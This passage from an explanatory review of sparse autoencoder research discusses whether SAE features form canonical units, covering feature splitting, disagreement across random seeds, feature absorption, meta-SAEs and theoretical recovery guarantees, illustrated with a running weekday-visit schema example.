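Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this hope. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Their method for testing completeness, SAE stitching, combines features from a small SAE with features from a larger one:

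ĥ = b + Σ ẑᵢ dᵢ + Σ ẑ′ⱼ d′ⱼ

The first sum runs over the features kept from the small SAE and the second over those taken from the larger one. Each feature keeps its own encoder, and b is a weighted average of the two SAEs' biases. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE probably represents the same information twice.

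There are too many combinations to try, so Leask and colleagues classified features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A feature from the larger SAE is "novel" if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below a threshold. Otherwise it is a "reconstruction" feature, a new version of something the smaller SAE already had.

They applied the method to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They also compared two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

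Small SAEs leave some information out altogether, as well as describing some of it too broadly. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these features to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's average squared error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 when it was not, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

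Reconstruction features have to replace old features instead of being added alongside them. Suppose a small dictionary has "Tuesday" and "visit" at right angles, and a larger one has a composite "Tuesday visit" halfway between them. The composite has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold, so stitching links it to both and exchanges the linked features as a group. Leask and colleagues found real features like this, with high similarity to several features in the smaller dictionary. Exchanging groups usually left fewer features active on each input, as we would expect if composites were replacing separate parts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the exchanges also reduced the error.

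Similarity alone can misclassify features. A composite of three unrelated, known features in equal proportions has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so the GPT-2 threshold would classify it as novel. But the case for incompleteness also rests on the measured drop in error, which composites of known features would not explain.

### Meta-SAEs and the parts of "Einstein"

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues built a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a language model's activations. The original dictionary had 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, and the meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-features". The meta-SAE approximates each original feature's direction as a weighted sum of about four meta-features.

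The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions were informative, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 sampled features, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the closest ordinary features and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse.

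This is good evidence that the directions in a large dictionary have a common structure, but weaker evidence that they are made of parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions. The description "famous scientist with a connection to Germany" also fits Max Planck, so whatever makes the Einstein feature specific to Einstein may lie partly in the unexplained variance. Some components also look more like associations than parts. For example, the feature for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

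Another explanation for the common structure is that features with similar effects on a model's predictions have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues suggested. Features for Einstein and Planck, for example, would both make words about physics more likely. A meta-SAE could therefore find a "scientist" component even if the model had a separate atom for each man.

Even as a list of Einstein's properties, the decomposition is what Barsalou called a feature list rather than a schema. It includes "Germany" but doesn't specify whether this refers to his birthplace, his citizenship or the language he wrote in.

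### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of different sizes might differ because each gives a different level of detail, but that can't explain differences between dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

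SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

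Leask and colleagues had found much more agreement. In their GPT-2 SAEs, 94 percent of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Their SAEs mostly had smaller dictionaries and used ReLU with an activity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly studied TopK. Paulo and Belrose themselves found more agreement with ReLU, with smaller dictionaries and with longer training.

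A larger study came from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often a feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, though their criterion was looser because it compared only directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The results also depended on the type of SAE:

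| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

A ReLU autoencoder with 91 active features and a TopK autoencoder with 32 reconstruct activations about equally well. The ReLU features are more stable, but almost three times as many have to be active at once.

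Results for other kinds of network vary widely. *PhysSAE* (2026) compared features across seeds for networks trained to solve physics equations, and found that only 1 to 2 percent had a similarity above 0.7. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that, at least in the early layers of a network trained on molecules, more than 80 percent of the features in a small dictionary reappeared in a larger one with a similarity above 0.9.

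Some disagreement comes from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched those of the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the features have settled. More data does not remove all the disagreement, however. In the GPT-2 study, about 8 percent of features still appeared in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens.

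### What the unstable features have in common

The unstable features in GPT-2 were less important than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable features, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely those are active. Removing the stable features did far more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features, which more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. Stable features may therefore provide most of what an account of concepts needs, although the Supreme Court feature shows that another dictionary can miss a recognisable concept.

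The unstable features rarely reappeared individually across runs, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. Two SAEs can describe the same region using different directions, just as two accurate maps of a town can use differently angled grids. Bhalla and colleagues give a related explanation for concepts that lie along curves.

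Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAE results can therefore vary between runs even when the data has a fixed list of features. The experiment does not show that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

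### Splitting can come from the training objective

Splitting can also occur when a model has atoms. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) showed that in the best possible solutions to the standard training objective, no feature is active only when another is. A dictionary with both "base64" and "digits in base64" breaks this rule, because the narrower feature is never active without the broader one.

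The reason is that the activity penalty can favour a composite such as "Tuesday visit" over its separate parts. Suppose a model has one general atom for base64 and three specific atoms for letters, digits and encoded text within it, all at right angles to one another. Suppose also that every base64 token activates the general atom and one specific atom equally. Three composites, each halfway between the general atom and one specific atom, can then reconstruct every token's vector exactly, with less activity than the four atoms need. The dictionary of composites is also smaller, so training favours it even though the base64 atom is real.

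The same penalty casts doubt on the idea that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features. Every direction has length 1, so the strengths of the active features must add up to at least the length of the vector they produce:

Σ ẑᵢ ≥ ‖Σ ẑᵢ dᵢ‖

A single feature pointing in the same direction as the vector reaches this minimum. If there is no penalty for adding features, the best dictionary has a separate feature for every direction in which an activation vector lies. Dorrell derives this result for very wide dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a case in which even a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. At this extreme, the features meant to represent parts of VISIT would each represent an entire visit.

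Dorrell's analysis assumes an ideal encoder and an activity penalty, so it does not carry over directly to TopK. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that larger dictionaries do recover more atoms if one limits the number of active features appropriately.

### Three conclusions to keep apart

Splitting and seed dependence do not show that models have no atoms, because both can occur when atoms exist, as Dorrell's analysis and the artificial data show. Leask and colleagues say they are "uncertain whether canonical units of analysis exist". The stability of many features does not prove that atoms exist either, since the same objective could produce the same useful summary each time. The stability does show that the features depend on what the model has learned, because most of it disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with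 random weights. Automatic methods could still give many of the features from that model plausible descriptions.

A more modest conclusion is that atoms exist but SAEs miss some of them. The evidence supports this only if we assume that a model has one definite list of atoms. In that case, most of the dictionaries examined here cannot have recovered the whole list, because independent runs disagree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that runs must agree if they are to find any true set of features. But these experiments cannot show whether such a list exists.

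The remaining possibility is that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. When they used single features to classify text from eight datasets, for example by the sentiment of a review or the language of a passage, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. Matching the level of detail to the purpose is the best-supported conclusion as a rule for using SAEs. It is much less certain as a claim about the model, which could have definite atoms even if a coarse summary of them were best for some tasks. It also does not explain seed dependence, because two dictionaries of the same size can suit a purpose equally well and still contain different features.

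### Can a schema do without a fixed level?

A schema account could let the right level depend on the purpose, because Barsalou-style frames need no lowest level. But it would need a reliable way to move between levels, and merging makes this harder than splitting does. If a larger dictionary replaces "Tuesday" and "visit" with composites such as "Tuesday visit" and "Tuesday meeting", no single feature fills the day slot any more. One would have to reconstruct "Tuesday" from every composite that includes it, and this would miss any Tuesday event that has no composite of its own.

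Seed dependence might be manageable if the primitives were groups of features or subspaces instead of individual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single features are. A subspace can also hold several values of one attribute, so it suits a slot better than a single direction does. But we can know that two runs share a subspace without knowing which values it contains or how they are ordered, and VISIT must represent that Monday follows Sunday.

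The schema needs both a broad and a narrow concept for the same sentence about a visit. Tom's rule about guests requires "weekday", while working out the day of Mara's next visit requires "Tuesday". Choosing one dictionary for each purpose would not be enough, because the broad concept has to remain available when the narrow one is present.

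## Does a general feature stay active when a specific one fires?

In trained SAEs, a general feature is often inactive when a more specific one is active. For example, a "weekday" feature might not fire on the word "Tuesday" when a "Tuesday" feature does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every SAE they tested. A feature with this gap fails the requirement that a primitive make the same contribution in every context.

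### The word "short"

Testing whether a feature misses cases requires knowing where it should be active, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with an undisputed answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to give. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new words. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold. If the probe succeeds on words left out of its training, the model represents the letter at that point, and the probe's weights give a direction for the letter.

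They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for the feature most similar to each probe. Usually one or two features stood out, but no SAE matched the probes' accuracy. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features rarely responded to wrong words but missed many right ones. In SAEs with many active features, they missed few right words but often responded to wrong ones.

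One feature in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Instead, a feature for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first feature was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

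Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had almost no effect. The model apparently uses the same direction for the first letter of "short" as for other words, although the SAE has made that direction part of the "short" feature. So the model could have an atom for S that makes the same contribution everywhere, even though the SAE's feature for S does not.

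### Counting absorbed cases

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement with four steps.

1. Find the main features for a letter. There is usually one, but a dictionary may have separate features for capital and lowercase L, for example. This kind of splitting is harmless, so both count as main features.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is inactive.
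3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than all the others and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words for which several features share the letter or the main feature is only weakly active. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the original word have little effect.

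The absorption rate varied widely between letters and was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that they trained on two other small language models.

### Later measurements

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Its version of the absorption measurement adds up how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction, so it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The increase was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced absorption.

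ReLU autoencoders had the worst absorption scores of the seven types, although their features were the most reproducible across random seeds in the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a feature can reappear across training runs and still fail to fire on some inputs where it should.

Automated descriptions can also miss these gaps. In the same benchmark, larger dictionaries generally had better interpretability scores but worse absorption. If a feature is active on 95 percent of words that start with S, the description "starts with S" will predict its activity well. The absorption score has had less scrutiny than some of the benchmark's other measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) left it out of its audit because it tests for one specific failure.

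First letters are an unusual concept because they concern spelling rather than meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the measurement to ten families of concepts in GPT-2, including weekdays, months, countries and animals. Three types of SAE had average absorption scores of 46 to 55 percent on these families, counting partial absorption. For first letters, the best of the three had complete absorption in 21.4 percent of cases. An SAE for the larger model Mistral-7B had complete absorption in 17.0 percent of cases and a score of 66.1 percent counting partial absorption. The problem therefore extends beyond spelling and beyond one model, though the ten-family average does not show how weekdays alone would score.

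### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let p be the model's direction for "weekday" and t its direction for "Tuesday". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation vector on a Tuesday is p + t. As with "Tuesday visit", a single feature with direction (p + t)/√2 gives the same vector with a total activity of about 1.41, instead of 2 with separate features. But because every Tuesday is a weekday, this feature can replace the plain "Tuesday" feature, so the dictionary doesn't have to grow.

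Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the "Tuesday" feature's direction contains a share δ of the weekday direction, so that it is (t + δp)/√(1 + δ²). An exact reconstruction then needs the "weekday" feature at strength 1 − δ and the "Tuesday" feature at strength √(1 + δ²). The total activity is

A(δ) = 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers it without worsening the reconstruction, however rare Tuesdays are.

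The encoder can produce these strengths. If the "weekday" feature has encoder weights p − δt, its activity is 1 on a Monday, whose vector has no Tuesday component, and 1 − δ on a Tuesday. At δ = 1, the feature is fully active on Mondays and inactive on Tuesdays. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for an SAE whose directions can have any length, where the total activity falls from 2 to 1.

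Absorption also occurred in a simulation with four known concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the more specific feature absorbed the general one. If the general concept also varied in strength, its feature remained active in the shared cases, but at about a fifth of its usual level. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. A similar simulation with a variant of TopK produced absorption without any activity penalty, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another under the limit on active features.

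A ReLU feature can detect the general concept, so its simplicity is not the cause. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that one such feature can separate a concept from everything else whenever a flat boundary can. A linear probe uses a flat boundary, so a ReLU feature with the same weights and threshold would be active wherever the probe recognises a word that starts with S.

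### Composite features

Parts that do not imply each other can also merge into one feature, as in "Tuesday visit". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of "red triangle". Because red things and triangles also occur separately, the dictionary still needs a feature for each, and the composite is an additional one.

Whether it deserves that place depends on what else could fill it. Suppose λ is 0.1, all concepts have strength 1 and lie at right angles, and the encoder always finds the best strengths. Adding a composite to a dictionary that already has both parts lowers the loss by

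(2 − √2)λ − λ²/4 ≈ 0.056

each time the parts occur together. Adding a feature for a concept that the dictionary lacks entirely lowers the loss by

(1 − λ/2)² ≈ 0.903

each time that concept occurs. The composite is the better addition only if the combination is at least 16 times as common as the missing concept. A small dictionary therefore has better uses for its features. As a dictionary grows, it runs out of common concepts to add, and composites become worthwhile.

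Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general result for concepts that vary along several dimensions. Even if a dictionary has a direction for each dimension and can reconstruct every vector exactly, adding any direction between those directions lowers the loss. The proof assumes an activity penalty, an ideal encoder and vectors spread evenly in all directions, so it does not apply to TopK.

A limited dictionary size does not prevent absorption, because a feature for "Tuesday and weekday" takes up one place, just as a feature for "Tuesday" does. Absorption occurred in the four-feature simulation even though the dictionary had no spare places.

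A general feature can also replace several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for this opposite loss. Suppose one activation vector represents k weekdays at once, as it might after "Tom is free on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday". Each day contributes the weekday direction plus α times a direction of its own. If each active feature has a fixed price λ whatever its strength, separate features for the days cost kλ. A single "weekday" feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, which makes it the cheaper choice when

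λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three days and α = 1, the threshold is 1.5. With one day, using the general feature is never more efficient, so this particular loss does not affect "Mara visits Tom on Tuesday". In simulations, trained TopK SAEs switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real language model is less direct because it consists of correlations between the theory's predictions and the dictionary's geometry.

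### Do sparsity and composition conflict?

A wider objection is that the variables most useful for thinking are compositional rather than sparse. For example, one might describe visits by their length, their formality and the distance travelled. Every visit has a value for all three, and the values can combine freely, so a few variables cover a huge number of cases. Because training penalises feature activity, an SAE may learn a separate feature for each common kind of visit, such as "short formal visit", even if the model computes with the three variables.

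Suppose each of three variables has ten possible values, and each value has its own direction at right angles to the others. A compositional dictionary needs 30 features, three of which are active for each visit, with a total activity of 3. A complete catalogue needs 1,000 features, but only one is active for each visit, with an activity of √3, or about 1.73. Sparsity therefore favours the catalogue, while a limit on dictionary size favours the compositional version.

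Language covers many topics, and any one sentence concerns only a few of them. If visits are a rare topic, the 970 extra features would usually be more useful for representing other topics. Training then tends to favor keeping the three variables for visits separate, even though all three are active together whenever a visit comes up. Sparsity is compatible with composition here because it comes mainly from most topics being absent, rather than from few features being active within a topic. The two conflict when a topic is common or the dictionary is large, and also wherever one concept implies another, since absorption needs no extra features.

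The benchmark results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the conflict occurs in practice. One of their tests tries to change one attribute without affecting another, such as making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. SAEs did best on this test, and on another of how well features separate concepts, with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one feature. But the features that are easiest to describe often come from SAEs with fewer active features. On a third test of separation, such high numbers were not best, so the best level of sparsity also depends on what one wants to separate.

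### A rule that skips Tuesdays

Suppose we express Tom's rule as "accept the visit if the 'weekday' feature is active", using a dictionary in which "Tuesday" has absorbed "weekday". The rule works on Monday and Wednesday but wrongly rejects Mara's visit on Tuesday. The usual checks would miss this mistake, because the reconstruction is accurate and every input that activates the "weekday" feature is a weekday. If the absorption is only partial, the "weekday" feature could fire on Tuesday at a fifth of its usual strength, and the result would depend on the threshold for counting it as active.

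If the features for all five weekdays absorbed the general feature, it would have no days left to fire on, and the result would be ordinary feature splitting. That would be easier to notice than the general feature failing to fire on a single day.

The model may still treat Tuesday correctly, because its activation vector contains the weekday direction either way. The mistake would then be in our description of its schema. This mistake causes practical problems when we use features to change a filler. Suppose Mara's visit moves from Tuesday to Thursday, and the "Thursday" feature has not absorbed "weekday". If we switch off "Tuesday" and switch on "Thursday", we remove the weekday direction along with Tuesday and don't put it back. The new vector represents a Thursday that is not a weekday. Moving the visit from Thursday to Tuesday instead adds the weekday direction a second time.

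Chanin and colleagues tried a similar exchange with letters, switching off the feature for a word's true first letter and switching on the feature for another letter. In the middle layers, some words changed completely while others did not change at all. Absorption could explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The guest slot could have the same problem, since only a person can fill it. If a dictionary has a feature for a frequently mentioned person, its general "person" feature might not be active when that person's name appears. The slot's rule would then exclude the people the dictionary represents in most detail.

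### Can a group of features replace the general one?

An obvious repair is to read "weekday" from every feature that contributes to it:

weekday strength = Σᵢ ẑᵢ (dᵢ · p)

On Monday, the "weekday" feature contributes 1. On Tuesday, the composite has strength √2 and its direction has a similarity of 1/√2 to p, so it also contributes 1. The formula makes the two contributions equal again, but we need to know p to use it. We could train a probe to find p, as Chanin and colleagues did for letters, but the probe can measure the weekday strength directly from the original activation vector. The primitive would then be the direction p, and we would no longer need the SAE to find it.

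One could instead list the features that imply "weekday". This is feasible for five days, but not for people, because there is no complete list of names. First letters have the same problem, because the absorbing features often respond to little more than one word. For the letter N, Chanin and colleagues found that a classifier using up to 15 features was hardly better than one using only the best feature.

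It is also hard to decide automatically which features belong on the list. Some methods look for a general feature that is active whenever a specific one is, but absorption destroys this pattern. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) reports that the pattern can also occur between unrelated features. One feature responded mainly to expressions of time, such as weekdays and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political feature would count as a special case of the time feature. The paper therefore also requires the directions of both features to match the specific concept.

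Another approach is to learn the groups during training. Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE that switches features on and off in groups of six. Whether a group is active can then represent "weekday", while the strengths of the features within it represent which weekday it is. In GPT-2, complete absorption of first letters fell from 21.4 percent with the best ordinary SAE to 8.7 percent. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 17.0 to 4.4 percent.

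For the ten families of concepts, the average score fell from 46.4 percent for the best ordinary SAE to 23.9 percent with groups of six. This comparison is less fair because it compares a whole group with single features. With groups of two, the score was 43.4 percent, so much of the improvement depends on group size. The results for first letters do not have this problem, since Dalili and Mahdavi scored individual directions for both kinds of SAE.

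The groups also preserved information about the specific concept. A simple classifier using the six strengths in one group identified the member of the family, such as the particular weekday, with 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with a best accuracy of 68.9 percent using up to six ordinary features. However, the grouped SAE was slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and short descriptions fitted its groups less well than they fitted single features.

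A group may represent a category without containing a single direction for it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that adding the direction for a general concept to a small model's activations made the model more likely to name the category, and that adding the direction for a specific member had the same median effect. A schema that used such a group would need one rule to decide whether the day is a weekday and another to decide which day it is. Dalili and Mahdavi had to train their classifier on labelled examples to get the second rule.

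## Do larger dictionaries converge on a fixed set of atoms?

Grouping features is a way to work around absorption. Peng and colleagues think an SAE can recover a lost general feature if its dictionary is large enough and enough features can be active at once. They assume a model has a fixed set of atoms, work out what SAEs of different sizes should then have in common, and look for it in real models. If they are right, "weekday" and "Tuesday" are both atoms of the model, and a good enough SAE has a feature for each.

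### When is a dictionary unique?

The theory rests on one postulate, a stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has M atoms with directions aᵢ, and every activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions in which no strength is negative and at most K are above zero. The atoms must also be well separated. For any list v of M numbers, at most 2K of them nonzero,

‖Σᵢ vᵢ aᵢ‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

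where γ is a fixed positive number. Under this condition the vector determines the strengths. If two lists of strengths gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and would produce a vector of length zero. The inequality then forces the difference itself to be zero.

Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other well-separated dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly. It assumes that the inputs are "rich", meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill all K dimensions. If "Tuesday" and "visit" always had equal strengths, for example, their sums would lie on a single line, and one composite could replace both.

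Suppose the inputs are rich and the model has M atoms, of which K are active at once. No other dictionary can represent the inputs with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with M features and at most K active must contain the same atoms in a different order. One with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active on some inputs. For example, if the model has 10,000 atoms with 20 active at once, a dictionary of 9,999 features would need 40 or more active on some inputs, so allowing slightly longer descriptions does not make a smaller dictionary possible.

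Peng and colleagues' proof links each atom to the features that reconstruct it in the rival dictionary. If that dictionary activates fewer than 2K features at once, they can pair each atom with a different one of its features, so it needs at least M features. They also provide versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematics, so doubts about the theory mostly concern its assumptions. Richness is a demanding assumption because, with only 1,000 atoms and K = 8, about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of atoms would have to occur. Some of these sets may be impossible in a model that represents one token at a time, since a single token rarely means both Tuesday and Saturday.

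### Why invent "sidewalktree"?

Nobody knows how many atoms a model has, and most SAEs may have far fewer features than that. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers these smaller dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m-th. A dictionary with m features recovers atom i whenever

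pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. To recover an atom is to have a feature that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms meet the condition, starting with the most common.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. In a tiny vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word and shortens the daily description. But describing a tree on its own then takes a second word, "nosidewalk". The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" are better because they also make a vocabulary of two words and describe a tree on its own more briefly.

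The example works only if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks. Theorem 2 therefore requires that when one atom is active, any other given atom is absent at least a certain fraction of the time. It also requires exactly K active atoms on every input, with strengths that vary freely. Some older recovery results are more restrictive. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, proves full recovery when atoms are so rare that almost no input has more than one.

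The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's share of inputs falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the number of features, m. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 features, a 32-fold increase, would raise the number of guaranteed atoms less than sixfold. SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on artificial data recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

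A more serious limitation is that the theorem considers only well-separated dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. A dictionary that contains "Tuesday", "visit" and the composite halfway between them is not well separated, because

Tuesday + visit − √2 × (Tuesday visit) = 0

Ordinary SAE training allows such dictionaries, and an activity penalty can even reward them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and that their simple encoders may be too weak to find the solutions the theorems describe.

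### Parents and children

Tuesday never occurs without a weekday, so this pair breaks the rule that every atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. Theorem 3 covers such cases for families of three atoms, one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, the dictionary contains a separate feature for each of the three atoms, and each feature's activity closely matches its atom's.

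The directions are less certain than the activity. For a parent p and a child t with strengths z_p and z_t,

z_p p + z_t t = (z_p + λz_t) p + z_t (t − λp)

A dictionary can therefore remove part of the "weekday" direction from "Tuesday" and compensate by activating "weekday" more strongly. This does not affect a rule that depends only on whether "weekday" is active, because each feature is still active on the same inputs.

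Absorption is the same exchange with a negative λ, which weakens "weekday" or switches it off. Theorem 3 excludes this by assuming that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. Absorption would then push the strength of "weekday" below zero, which an SAE does not allow. It is unclear whether real concepts meet this assumption. If "weekday" and "Tuesday" always had the same strength, the theorem would not apply to them.

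The result need not contradict Dorrell's proof that in the best dictionaries no feature is active only when another is, because that proof assumes an activity penalty, whereas Theorem 3 limits only the number of active features. So even if the atoms are real, whether a dictionary has a feature for "weekday" as well as one for "Tuesday" can depend on how researchers enforce sparsity.

### Tests on two embedding models

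Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can find texts with similar meanings. They collected vectors for about 90 million texts from 13 datasets, including many questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. They then trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, raising k from 32 for the smallest to 128 for the largest.

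The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones. A direction counted as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. For three of the sizes, the researchers also trained a second Gemini SAE with a different random seed.

| Dictionary size | Persistent in Gemini | Persistent in Nemotron | Matched in Gemini with another seed |
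|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70 percent of features persisted at a dictionary size of 4,096, which is hard to explain if larger dictionaries simply divide everything more finely. Consistent with Theorem 2, the number of persistent Gemini directions also grew with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, and common features were clearly more likely to persist than rare ones at all but the smallest sizes.

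But the share of directions that persisted was lowest at 32,768 features, even though directions at that size had to match only two larger dictionaries and those at 4,096 had to match five. Almost half of the directions at 32,768 had no partner even in another dictionary of the same size. The theory can explain this because larger dictionaries contain more rare features, and rare atoms are the last to settle. However, nobody knows M or C, so the same explanation would fit almost any share. The results show that the stable core grows, but not that the dictionaries are approaching a complete list of atoms.

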